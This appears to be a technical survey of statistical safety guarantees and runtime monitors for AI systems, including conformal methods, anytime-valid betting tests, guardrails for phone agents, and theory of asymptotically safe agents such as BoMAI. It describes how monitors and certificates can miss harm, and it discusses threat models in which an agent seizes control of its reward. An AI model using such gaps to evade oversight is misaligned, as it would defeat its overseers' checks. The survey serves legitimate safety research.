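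When β is above 1/2, the range is too narrow for the oracle, so the method has to depart from it repeatedly. Over a block of n steps, the oracle's deviation typically moves by about √n, while the method's can move by at most 2κT^(1−β). If n is a large enough multiple of T^(2−2β), the oracle moves about twice as far as the method can, so the two must disagree about √n times. The run contains T/n such blocks, so the total number of disagreements is about T/√n, which is of order T^β. At β = 1, the method departs from the oracle at a fixed fraction of all steps, however long the run is.

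Gui and colleagues reach the smallest possible order with a simple rule. The rule normally outputs the ordinary conformal set. If a miss would push D_T above its upper limit, it outputs the full set, and if a hit would push D_T below its lower limit, it outputs the empty set. Adaptive conformal inference accumulates more disagreements because its threshold keeps fluctuating around the right value, by about the square root of the current step size. In simulations of 250,000 steps, the new rule satisfied its constraint at every step, and adaptive conformal inference accumulated disagreements faster at all three values of β compared.

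For harm, usually only the upper limit matters. In an appendix, Gui and colleagues let the two limits have different exponents and show that the smaller exponent determines the penalty. With a loose lower limit, even a constant upper limit carries a penalty of only order √T. This is because the oracle's excess misses seldom exceed a few multiples of √T, so it is enough to prevent about that many, and each forced full set can prevent one.

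These results are about the number of disagreements, not the size of the sets, and they apply to independent data whose scores have a continuous distribution. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep sets informative under drift while meeting such a constraint.

### A quota that no run may exceed

A constant upper limit still lets the misses exceed αT by a fixed number. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, allows no excess. This applies the strict always guarantee to misses, so there can be at most αt misses after any step t, whatever the data. At α = 10%, the first nine outputs must therefore be full sets.

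Liu's example is a factory where a model lists each part's possible faults before inspection. A fault missing from the list needs immediate correction, and the budget grows by one correction with every tenth part. Misses that exceed the budget can't be corrected, even if the average miss rate recovers later. A guarantee from sequential testing, which accepts a small chance of violation, would still leave some runs without enough corrections.

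Liu measures excess set size, which is the expected total size of the method's sets minus that of a benchmark's. The benchmark is a predictor that knows the distribution and uses the smallest possible sets that miss with probability α at every step, without being bound by any quota. The excess has two main sources.

A method's sets are larger than necessary when it makes fewer misses than its quota allows. They can also be larger on average when the miss probability varies. In one of Liu's examples, the smallest average set size at a miss probability q is 1 − 5q/4 + q²/4. A constant q of 10% gives an average size of 0.8775, whereas alternating between 5% and 15% gives 0.8781. The average is higher because the size is a convex function of q, and the difference grows with the square of how far q moves from its average.

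How fast the price grows depends on when one evaluates it:

| What is evaluated | Order of the smallest price | Value at T = one million, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Expected excess size at a known final step T | log T | 14 |
| Largest expected excess size at any fixed step up to T | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| Expected value of the worst excess in each run, found in hindsight | √T | 1,000 |

When the final step is known, Liu's method counts every sequence of remaining hits and misses that stays within the quota and uses it up exactly at the end. It sets the miss probability to the share of these sequences that begin with a miss. With α = 10% and T = 20, for example, the quota allows no misses before step 10, one in total from step 10 to step 19, and two in total at step 20. Every valid sequence therefore has one miss somewhere in steps 10 to 19 and another at step 20. This makes the miss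 probability 1/10 at step 10, and 1/9 at step 11 if there has been no miss yet. At step 20 the method outputs the empty set to use up the quota.

The logarithm arises because ordinary coin tosses would meet the quota at every step with probability only of order 1/√T. To make this certain, a calibration method must shift the miss probabilities away from α, and the total squared shift must be at least of order log √T, which is half of log T.

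Ending with no unused quota works only if the deployment stops on schedule. To keep the expected excess low at every step, Liu's second method keeps a reserve of unused quota between zero and a width W. It tends to use larger sets when the reserve is nearly empty and smaller ones when it is nearly full. Holding the reserve adds a loss of at most order W. A narrow reserve also requires frequent corrections, which add a loss of about 1/W² per step. Over T steps, the combined loss scales as W + T/W², which is smallest when W is of order T^(1/3). For example, with a million steps and a W of 100, both terms equal 100.

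The increase in set size is larger when measured in hindsight because luck differs between runs. On an unlucky run, about √T more misses than expected would have occurred, and the method has to use larger sets to prevent them. On a lucky run it can use smaller sets, which cancels the increase in the average over runs, but picking the worst moment of each run afterwards removes this cancellation.

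No single method can achieve the smallest possible excess at both a fixed final step and every earlier step. Liu proves that any method with an excess of order log T at the final step must have an expected excess of at least order √(T/log T) at some earlier step.

These penalties remain even if the method knows the distribution perfectly, so they come from chance. This result assumes independent data, a full set of finite size, and a size curve that is roughly parabolic around α. If the curve is a straight line, variation adds no penalty, and in Liu's example of this kind all three penalties stay below one. Meeting the quota requires none of these assumptions, but the true answer has to arrive before the next prediction. If answers are delayed by up to a known maximum, each penalty keeps its order.

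On stable data, the penalty per step for meeting the quota at every step becomes negligible, since T^(1/3)/T goes to zero, but it is noticeable over shorter runs. On a data set of California house prices with α = 10%, ordinary adaptive conformal inference exceeded the quota in every run, by up to 12 misses. Liu added a guard that outputs the full set whenever another miss could break the quota. This removed every violation and lengthened the intervals by 2.9% for one model and 4.1% for another.

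### A safety filter for robots

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* applies the method to control, which has no exact counterpart to a full set. A task controller steers a simulated car towards a goal. A learned value function estimates how safe each proposed action is, and a backup controller chooses the action with the highest estimate. A conventional filter switches to the backup when the estimate for the task controller's action falls below a fixed threshold.

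The new filter, ACoFi, adds a margin to this threshold. It calculates the margin from past cases in which the value function was too optimistic, and adjusts it by adaptive conformal inference. An error occurs when the estimate is too high by more than the margin. After too many errors, the margin becomes infinite and the backup takes over. Adaptive conformal inference gives the filter its α + o(1) bound on violations of the learned safety constraint.

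In the simpler test, the car had to avoid two obstacles using overhead images. Each figure is the average number of steps per run that violated the learned constraint, over 16 runs of about 600 steps each, with α = 20%.

| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random changes in speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random changes in steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
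| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Every car reached its goal five times. The violation rates with ACoFi are at most 0.4%, far below the 20% the theorem permits. Even without its early allowance, the theorem would have permitted about 120 violations in 600 steps, so it explains little of the result.

A harder test, CarGoal, had movable obstacles and lasted 1,000 steps. The average number of violations fell from 287.2 without a filter to 140.1 with a fixed threshold, 36.0 with ACoFi at α = 20%, and 19.9 at α = 10%. But the car reached 5.92 goals per run without a filter, 1.16 with the fixed threshold, 1.20 with ACoFi at α = 20%, and 0.80 at α = 10%. ACoFi was safer than the fixed threshold with little loss in goals reached, but both methods cut the number of goals by about four-fifths or more compared with no filter.

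The paper calls its guarantee soft and acknowledges that early violations are the feedback that makes the filter more cautious. The guarantee also applies to the learned safety value, which may not match the real danger. When the margin is infinite, the step counts as correct by definition, whatever the car does next.

The paper extends the bound to the steps where the task controller acts, but its theorem averages over all steps. In CarGoal at α = 10%, the backup acted on 463 of 1,000 steps. If every violation fell on the task controller's 537 steps, a 10% violation rate over all steps would be almost 19% on those steps.

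A hard quota like Liu's would need an action that is certain to be safe, just as a full prediction set is certain to contain the answer. ACoFi has only its backup controller, which nobody has certified as safe.

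## What can be certified at every moment of a deployment?

An operator certifying a running agent gets a new observation at each step and will want to check the result each time. But a standard 95% confidence limit is wrong in at most one test in 20 only if the number of trials is fixed in advance. If the operator recalculates the limit after every action of an agent with a constant harm probability, it will almost surely be wrong at some step. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, by which the largest excursions of R_n, measured in standard deviations, grow without bound, like √(2 ln ln n).

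Scientists often make this mistake. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant. The paper describes methods that are anytime-valid, meaning that their guarantees hold at all steps at once with a stated probability, so one can check the results or stop at any moment.

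### Betting that the agent is safe

Suppose an operator has a harm budget of 5% and wants to rule out the hypothesis that p_t is at least 5% at every step. Imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets, before each step, that the next action will be harmless. If the size of the bet is λ, the step multiplies the stake by

1 − λ(h_t − 0.05)

Given the past, the expected value of this multiplier is 1 − λ(p_t − 0.05), which is at most 1 whenever p_t is at least 5%. So under the hypothesis, the stake can't grow on average, even if the steps depend on one another or the gambler changes λ in response to earlier steps. Statisticians call such a stake a test supermartingale, the main example of an e-process.

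Ville's inequality (1939) states that a stake that starts at 1, never becomes negative and can't grow on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. To see why, suppose a gambler stops as soon as the stake reaches 20. The average stake on stopping is still at most 1, but it would be above 1 if the probability of reaching 20 were above 1/20. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains the inequality in terms of fair bets, where the chance of ever doubling one's money is at most one half. Markov's inequality gives the same bound for a single step chosen in advance, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as the extension of Markov's to all steps at once.

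For an error level of 5%, the stake has to reach 20. With λ = 0.526, half the largest bet that can't put the gambler in debt, each harmless action multiplies the stake by about 1.026 and each harmful one halves it. After 116 harmless actions in a row, the stake passes 20 and the operator can reject the hypothesis. Each harmful action raises the number of harmless actions needed by about 27. If p_t were at least 5% at every step, the stake would reach 20 in at most one deployment in 20, however long the operator kept watching.

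The choice of λ affects how quickly evidence accumulates. With the largest possible bet, 1.053, the stake reaches 20 after 59 harmless actions, the same number a standard test with a fixed sample size needs, but a single harmful action reduces the stake to zero permanently. Even a bet of 0.526 is too large for an agent whose true harm probability is 4%, because the stake almost surely shrinks to zero in the long run although the agent is within its budget. With a bet of 0.21, the stake would grow and take roughly 2,700 steps to reach 20. Since nobody knows the true probability, practical methods usually set the bet from the record so far.

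The threshold can also be higher than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives a lower one for operators who commit to a final step N. They can stop earlier, but the error level may no longer hold if they keep monitoring after N.

### What the stake proves about the future

A stake of 20 is evidence against the hypothesis that p_t is at least 5% at every step. Rejecting this hypothesis shows only that p_t was below 5% at some step. But if the gambler keeps λ constant, then with probability at least 95%, the average of p_t so far is below 5% at every step where the stake is 20 or more. If λ varies, the same holds for an average of p_t weighted by the bets.

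Both conclusions cover only steps the agent has already taken. An agent whose p_t is zero for 116 steps and 100% afterwards would be certified after step 116 and take a harmful action at step 117.

A confidence sequence has the same limitation. It bounds the average harm probability so far, at every step at once. A simple one uses Hoeffding's inequality, in its version for dependent steps. At a given step n, the bound below fails with probability at most δ/(n(n+1)). These probabilities add up to δ over all n, so with probability at least 1 − δ, for every n,

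(p_1 + … + p_n)/n ≤ R_n + √( ln(n(n+1)/δ) / (2n) )

With δ = 5%, the allowance on top of R_n is 9.2 percentage points after 1,000 steps, 3.3 after 10,000 and 0.39 after a million. Someone who checked only once, at step 10,000, could use an allowance of 1.2 points. More refined versions of the bound replace ln n with ln ln n.

If p_t is constant, betting gives a much tighter bound for agents that rarely do harm. One gambler bets against each possible harm probability, and the operator rules out a probability once its gambler's wealth reaches 20. If each gambler makes half the largest possible bet, 10,000 harmless actions rule out all probabilities above about 0.06%.

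When p_t is constant, a bound on the past also covers the future. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, relies on this. The method draws repeated answers to one question from a fixed model and checks each for hallucination. Once the draws certify that the hallucination probability is within budget, the system releases the next answer. Otherwise it abstains. The certificate applies to the next answer because the model, the question and the sampling settings haven't changed. However, with the betting test above and a 5% budget, the system would need at least 59 answers without a hallucination before it could release one.

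If an agent changes, its past harm rate can bound its future harm rate only under an assumption about how fast it can change. Suppose p_t can rise by at most one millionth per step, and its average over the last 10,000 steps is at most 1%. Then p_t is now at most 1.5%, and in another 10,000 steps it will be at most 2.5%. Without a limit on how fast p_t can rise, the average does not bound p_t at the next step.

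### Alarms are easier than certificates

The gambler can also bet on harm. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the hypothesis that a model's risk is within budget at every step. With a budget of 5%, each step multiplies the gambler's stake by 1 + λ(h_t − 0.05), where h_t is the harm at step t and λ sets the size of the bet. The monitor raises an alarm once the starting stake has grown 20-fold. If the risk stays within budget, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 1 in 20, however the data shift.

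This alarm is useful even when the agent is changing, because rejecting the hypothesis shows that the risk exceeded the budget at some step, which is what the operator wants to know. For a changing agent, the reversed test would show only that the risk was within budget at some step, which is of little use. Timans and colleagues therefore set up the reversed test, which certifies safety, only for independent data from a fixed distribution.

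An alarm can still come late. With a constant λ of 1, five harmful actions in a row at the start are enough to trigger it. After 1,000 harmless actions, the gambler has lost almost all their money, and triggering the alarm takes 82 harmful actions in a row. A gambler who bets only when the recent record looks bad avoids most of this loss.

Monitoring a running average adds a further delay. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tracks models that adapt during use, and warns when a lower confidence bound on the average loss so far rises above the loss before deployment. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a similar rule with a tolerance margin. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and its harm probability then jumps to 20%. Its average harm probability passes 5% only after another 3,333 steps, by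 which time it has done harm about 667 times. A monitor that warns when this average passes 5% would have the same delay even if it used the exact value of p_t at every step.

### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo apply the betting method to models that keep learning. In their example, a hospital updates its question-answering model every week by training a small set of added weights (LoRA).

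They argue that the hospital's contract, which caps errors at 5%, rules out most existing guarantees. Privacy rules stop the hospital from pooling its data with other hospitals, so a guarantee averaged over many deployments doesn't cover this one. A guarantee on the long-run average, such as the one adaptive conformal inference provides, allows too many errors early on. An error rate five percentage points above the cap over the first thousand answers already breaks the contract, even if the average later falls.

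Their method, Conformal Selective Acting, decides which of the model's drafts to release:

1. The model answers each question five times. The share of answers that agree serves as a confidence score, which the operator has calibrated on separate data.
2. There are 15 candidate thresholds for the score. Each has its own gambler, who bets that fewer than 5% of the drafts it would release are wrong.
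3. A verifier checks every draft, including those the system withholds. Each threshold that would have released the draft updates its stake.
4. A threshold is certified when its stake reaches 300. With 15 gamblers, this keeps the total chance of a false certificate at or below 5%.
5. The system uses the most permissive certified threshold for the next question. If none is certified, it releases nothing.

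The gamblers set λ to the gap between the budget and the observed error rate, divided by (1 − α)², with a cap. At a 5% budget the cap is 0.526, as in the earlier example, but the formula gives at most 0.055, even with a perfect record. At that λ, reaching 300 takes about 2,060 correct drafts, compared with 220 at the cap. Some of those drafts can come from data collected before the deployment.

The main theorem bounds the error rate R_N among the first N released answers. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, for all N at once,

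R_N ≤ α + ν + c_1 √(L/N) + c_2 L/N, where L = ln(1/δ) + ln ln(eN + e)

Here ν is an average allowance for drift, and c_1 and c_2 are constants. The limsup corollary covers the case where everything after α goes to zero. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, but one can follow them through the proof. For α = 5%, δ = 10% and no drift:

| Released answers | Highest error rate the bound allows |
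|---|---|
| 100 | 22.9% |
| 1,000 | 10.9% |
| 10,000 | 7.0% |
| 100,000 | 5.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.2% |

So the bound doesn't exclude the early cluster that motivates the paper, an error rate of 10% over the first thousand answers. The bound is looser than it needs to be because it ignores the low variance of rare events. If every released answer had at most a 5% chance of being wrong, 100 errors in the first thousand would be more than seven standard deviations above the expected number. Protection against such a cluster therefore comes from the limit on each answer's chance of error, and that limit depends on the assumptions.

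### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee assumes that the model and its score are fixed before each draft is checked, so the result can influence only later rounds. An operator can ensure this by design. The guarantee also assumes that risk is monotone, meaning that a more permissive threshold never has a lower error rate. It covers only errors that the verifier detects.

Khosravi and Huo's most demanding assumption is that the frontier, their term for the most permissive threshold that is safe at a given time, never falls, or falls by no more than a declared amount. They need this assumption because their proof shows only that, with high probability, no threshold is certified before it first becomes safe. As is usual for a betting test, this establishes that a certified threshold was safe at some point, but not that it stays safe.

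The paper tests this in one experiment with live updates, in which the frontier fell after three of the seven updates. It describes the assumption as approximately satisfied, on the grounds that the total drift was bounded, at about 0.40. But under the paper's own corollary, a drift of 0.40 lets the error probability at a certified threshold rise 40 percentage points above the budget. The budget was 40%, so the bound is 80%.

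A second version of the algorithm withdraws all certificates at preset times and starts again, losing roughly 100 to 400 rounds per restart. It allows the frontier to fall by at most one grid step between consecutive restarts.

### How well it worked

In the largest experiment, Khosravi and Huo replayed recorded answers to eight benchmarks in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. They tried six budgets from 5% to 30%, with ten random orders each, and counted no violations in any of the 480 streams. At one selected budget per benchmark, the method released between 29% and 72% of answers, while adaptive conformal inference exceeded the budget in every stream.

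The selected budgets were mostly 20% or more. At the 5% cap in the hospital's contract, the method released nothing on any of the four medical benchmarks. It released something at 5% only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the model's error rate was already 5%.

The paper attributes such refusals to the absence of any valid threshold, but its other results make this doubtful. Conformal Selective Acting released no answers on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a 10% budget. Two competing methods released 24% and 28% of answers with error rates of 6.9% and 8.0%, so a workable threshold for that budget seems to have existed.

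The model in the live experiments is closer to a learning agent. The researchers generated 10,300 answers in rounds of 100, and after each round they trained the model on the answers the verifier had accepted.

| Benchmark | Live answers | Error rate with no gate | Budget | Share released | Error rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 800 | 51.2% | 40% | 53.3% | 32.2% |
| MedQA | 2,000 | 28.7% | 25% | 52.0% | 19.8% |
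| HEAD-QA | 4,000 | 28.5% | 30% | 90.9% | 27.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 2,000 | 19.0% | 15% | 64.7% | 10.1% |
| CaseHOLD | 1,500 | 38.3% | 35% | 59.7% | 28.5% |

They again report no violations in 100 replications. This isn't a hard test on HEAD-QA, a Spanish health licensing exam, because the budget was higher than the error rate without a gate. At budgets of 20% and 25% on the same benchmark, the method released nothing.

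The violation count is also lenient. It starts only after the first 500 released answers, although a contract like the hospital's would cover those too. On MATH, with a budget of 40%, the running error rate after that point reached 57.7% in at least one replication. The paper doesn't count this as a violation because the theorem adds an allowance to the budget. With the constants from the proof, the allowance at 500 answers would be about 8 points, so the reported count of zero violations must depend on a larger allowance.

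Each replication also shuffled the live answers and went through them five times. The model's weights changed while it was producing the answers, but shuffling spreads the effects of those changes evenly over the stream. The replications therefore provide little evidence about drift in one direction, which is the main worry with a system that learns.

A third experiment did test harmful orderings, such as easy questions followed by hard ones, in 160 streams covering 16 conditions. Adaptive conformal inference had violations in 135 streams. Conformal Selective Acting had none, but it released nothing in nine of the 16 conditions. Releasing nothing is safe, though it conflicts with the paper's claim that the method avoids refusing in every condition.

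Checking every draft can be expensive if the verifier is a person or another large model. When the researchers checked a random 10% of drafts, the first certificate took 705 rounds on average instead of 70, and 6 of 20 streams exceeded the budget. The theorem allows failure in one stream in five, so six could be bad luck.

### A guarantee on average for agents that operate phones

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more agent-like setting, in which a model taps, types and swipes on a phone. A second model, the Guardian, gives each proposed action a risk score. If the score is at most a threshold τ, the phone executes the action. Otherwise, a third model decides whether to abort, reconsider or ask the user to confirm.

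To choose τ, they use n labelled steps from earlier sessions and count the harmful actions that each threshold would have let through. They take the largest τ for which

(number of harmful actions executed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With n = 1,075 steps and α = 5%, τ may let through at most 52 harmful actions. If these steps and the next one are exchangeable, the next step is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the expected rate of executed harm is at most α.

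This is a bound on an expectation, so it doesn't limit the harm in a particular run, as in the earlier example of one defective copy in a hundred. Conformal Selective Acting instead bounds the running rate of a single deployment, with a stated probability of failure.

The rate also counts harmful actions as a share of all proposed steps, including those the phone never executes, but Feng and colleagues say a 1% budget means that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. In their tests on 150 harmful tasks, executed harmful actions made up 4.37% of all proposed steps and 5.34% of executed steps. Without CORA, the agent they built on had a lower rate per proposed step (3.58%) but a higher rate per executed step (6.42%), because it executed a much smaller share of its steps.

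On a separate set of 1,075 steps, CORA's executed-harm rate was 2.42%, about half the 5% target. In another test, which compared versions of the third model, the rate at the calibrated threshold was 5.67%. The excess over the target is small enough to be due to chance. But the phone also executed more actions in that test, perhaps because the third model let through some actions that had been rejected, and the guarantee doesn't cover those actions.

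Exchangeability is hard to defend for an agent, since each tap changes the next screen. Feng and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping whole sessions together when they split their data. They also propose weighting old steps to match the apps now in use, but don't claim that this restores the full guarantee. Exchangeability is even harder to defend when the agent learns. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) studies monitors for forecasting models that adapt during use, and warns that adaptation can amplify the dependence between the successive scores a monitor receives. If a phone agent learned from its sessions, its steps would also become less like those used to set the threshold τ, while τ stayed fixed.

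## Can a learning agent be safe throughout its life, or only in the limit?

A hospital's model can withhold its answers until a verifier has checked enough drafts, but some learning agents have to act to find out what their actions do, and some of their mistakes may be permanent. Several early safety theorems for such agents were eventual guarantees. In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen described one of them, a proof that a certain agent is "benign" in the limit, and asked whether there was a stronger guarantee to aim for.

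### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) give the full proof in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They worry that a capable agent trained to maximise reward might do best by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator types in its observations and rewards. It maximises only the reward of the current episode, and the episode ends automatically before the door opens. By the time a plan could affect the outside world, the rewards it was meant to increase are already fixed.

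BoMAI still has to learn that this is how its world works. It starts with prior weights on many possible world-models, updates them with new data, and plans with the most probable one. A model can fit all the data so far and still be dangerously wrong. For example, it might equate the reward with the number in a certain memory cell, which someone outside could later change. Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its rewards don't depend on what the episode's actions do to the outside world. To favour benign models, they multiply a model's prior weight by a factor β, between 0 and 1, for every cell of memory it needs during an episode. Simulating the outside world as well as the room should take more memory than simulating the room alone.

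Their theorem is that, as β goes to 0, the probability that BoMAI's model is benign in every episode from some point on tends to 1. This is a little weaker than the post's "with probability 1", because for any fixed β the model may have some chance of never becoming permanently benign. The theorem assumes that the prior gives some weight to the true environment, that any accurate but non-benign model needs more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The evidence for the memory assumption is thin: among the better agents on a public leaderboard, memory use grew with the size of the environment.

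The proof has two parts, and only the second depends on the limit. For the first, suppose the prior makes the true model 1,000 times as likely as all the models that need more memory put together. The ratio of how well those models fit the data to how well the true model does behaves like a gambler's stake in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%, so with at least 99.9% probability BoMAI never uses a model that needs more memory than the true one. But a model that uses little memory is guaranteed to be benign only once its predictions are accurate, and the theorem doesn't bound how long that takes. Until then, BoMAI may plan with a small, inaccurate model in which influencing the outside world increases reward.

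The design needs a human mentor as well as the sealed room. The mentor takes over for whole episodes when BoMAI expects to learn enough from watching. In the limit, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the mentor's share of episodes goes to zero. The algorithm needs far more computation than any computer could perform.

### What cosmic rays rule out

Cohen then argues in the post that safety over a whole lifetime can't have probability one. Some finite sequence of observations would lead even an agent that learns what people value, and interprets evidence perfectly, to conclude that people would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a positive probability that they produce exactly that sequence. The argument doesn't rule out safety in the limit, since flipped bits remain a tiny share of the total.

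It also doesn't rule out safety at every step with probability at least 1 − δ over a finite lifetime. If the chance of a disastrous corruption is 10⁻¹⁵ per step, the total chance over a billion steps is at most one in a million. As far as cosmic rays are concerned, the agent is then safe at every step with probability at least 99.9999%, though not with probability one.

If the agent ran forever, a constant hazard would break the weaker guarantee too. But one commenter suggested that the hazard might shrink fast enough for the guarantee to hold, because an agent with more data would need more false data to change its beliefs.

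Safety in the limit is a poor substitute for either guarantee when harm is permanent, because an agent that kills everyone at step 1,000 and does no harm afterwards is still safe in the limit.

Two of the replies proposed stronger goals. One was a PAC-type bound, under which the agent is within ε of optimal by time T, with a failure probability that shrinks as T grows. This would give a specific time, which the limit result doesn't, but it wouldn't constrain the agent's behaviour before T. The other, from Vanessa Kosoy, was delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent hands each decision to an advisor unless it is confident enough that the advisor might have made the same choice. If the advisor never falls into a trap and always has some small chance of choosing the best action, the agent's expected loss over its whole life is small compared with the reward it could have earned.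 Kosoy had proved this for environments with finitely many states. The agent must also become more cautious as its planning horizon gets longer.

### When exploration is fatal

Asymptotic optimality is a well-known limit guarantee, but the behaviour needed to achieve it is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

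The value of a policy after a given history is its expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the gap between its value and the best achievable value almost surely goes to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over time goes to zero. Both definitions measure the gap from the agent's current position. An agent stuck in a pit with no way out therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

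Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event almost surely either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan, lasting a fixed number of steps, would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability ε. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible.

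If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent either destroys itself or ends up with no recognisable opportunity to do so. The second outcome is called incapacitation. A working autopilot always has some way to crash the plane, so an autopilot without one has presumably lost control of the plane.

The theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a state of near-perfect rewards forever, since it would then have no reason to keep exploring. Suppose the agent tries some plan ten times and then gives it up, although the situation it applies to keeps recurring. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the agent carries out the plan for the eleventh time, after which all rewards are perfect. Because the agent never makes an eleventh attempt, its experience is the same in both. A computer could simulate the second environment, so the agent must be asymptotically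 optimal there too. But in that environment it passes up a perfect future every time the situation recurs, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The agent must therefore keep trying the plan forever. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, it almost surely won't survive them all.

A weakly asymptotically optimal agent has the same problem if the dangerous situations make up a positive share of all steps in the long run.

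The danger comes from guaranteeing good performance in every computable environment, however far-fetched. An agent that only maximises expected reward under its prior has no such guarantee to meet, so it need not try everything and may stop exploring. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step, which may never come, and 1 from then on. If the second action still gives 0 at step 100, the probability that it will always give 0 is 102/103, and the expected loss from trying it again exceeds the expected gain. The agent therefore stops trying it, though it could be missing out on doubled rewards forever.

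Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the issue by assuming that every state can be reached from every other, so the agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent, Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act. The probability that Mentee defers depends on how much it expects to learn, and goes to zero over time. In the limit, Mentee's value is at least the mentor's. They tested it in a grid of 100 cells, about a fifth of them traps, with a mentor who avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee outperformed the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents while deferring on about 7% of steps.

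Mentee needs a trustworthy mentor and a prior that includes the true environment. It also aims only to match the mentor's performance, which may fall well short of optimal. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but it can still destroy itself when acting on its own if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

### Asking for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) also use a mentor, but they count the risk at every step and don't need a prior. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff of a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in it, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds.

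Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to go to zero as T grows, while the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help also goes to zero. Their regret goal is much stricter than the usual one, which only requires average regret per round to go to zero. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent has a 1/√T chance of catastrophe in each round. The average chance goes to zero as T grows, but for T = 10,000 it is 1% per round, and the agent's chance of surviving all 10,000 rounds is less than one in 10⁴³. To keep the total chance of catastrophe at 1%, the average chance per round would have to be about one in a million.

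The agent never observes the payoffs, because a real agent sees only whether a catastrophe has happened, not how likely it was. It learns only what the mentor would do. To use this, it needs an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor's action for one input is safe, it is nearly as safe for a similar input. Under this assumption, using the mentor's answer for input x′ instead of its answer for the actual input x changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between the inputs, for some constant L. If L is 0.1 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, the added risk is at most 0.1 percentage points.

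Access to a mentor isn't enough on its own to keep a learning agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds can have arbitrarily bad regret in the worst case, even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe. Without constant supervision, a catastrophe is almost certain in some settings.

The situation improves if the agent knows that the mentor's policy belongs to some class that is simple enough. Their algorithm then achieves both goals under either of two conditions:

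- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. Any finite class meets this condition.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, a weaker requirement, and the adversary can't concentrate the inputs too heavily on a small region.

These are the same conditions under which a learner can make its average regret approach zero when each mistake does little harm. With a mentor and local generalization, a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense is also learnable when a single mistake could be fatal.

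The guarantee covers every round of a run, but only relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per round, it has a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 rounds, so an agent that causes a catastrophe immediately has a regret of only 0.7%. Regret also depends on how the mentor would do on the inputs the agent encounters, which leaves a serious gap in the guarantee for agents whose actions change their surroundings. If such an agent gets itself into a position where the mentor would fail too, the failure adds nothing to its regret.

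### A bound on harm from every plausible theory

Another approach is to check each proposed action before the agent takes it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail that uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory predicts how likely an action is to cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimated risk is too high. In their setup, one of the theories is true, but nobody knows which.

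Their first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. For each action, the guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. From some observation N onward, the true probability of harm is at most what this theory predicts. This holds because the posterior probability of the true theory goes to 1, so the guardrail eventually picks another theory only if that theory predicts at least as much harm. The guarantee is eventual, with an unknown N, and most agents' observations aren't independent.

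The second result does not require independence and holds from the first step. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and shortlists each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let P* be the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δP*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all steps and for all actions, the true probability of harm is at most the highest that any shortlisted theory predicts.

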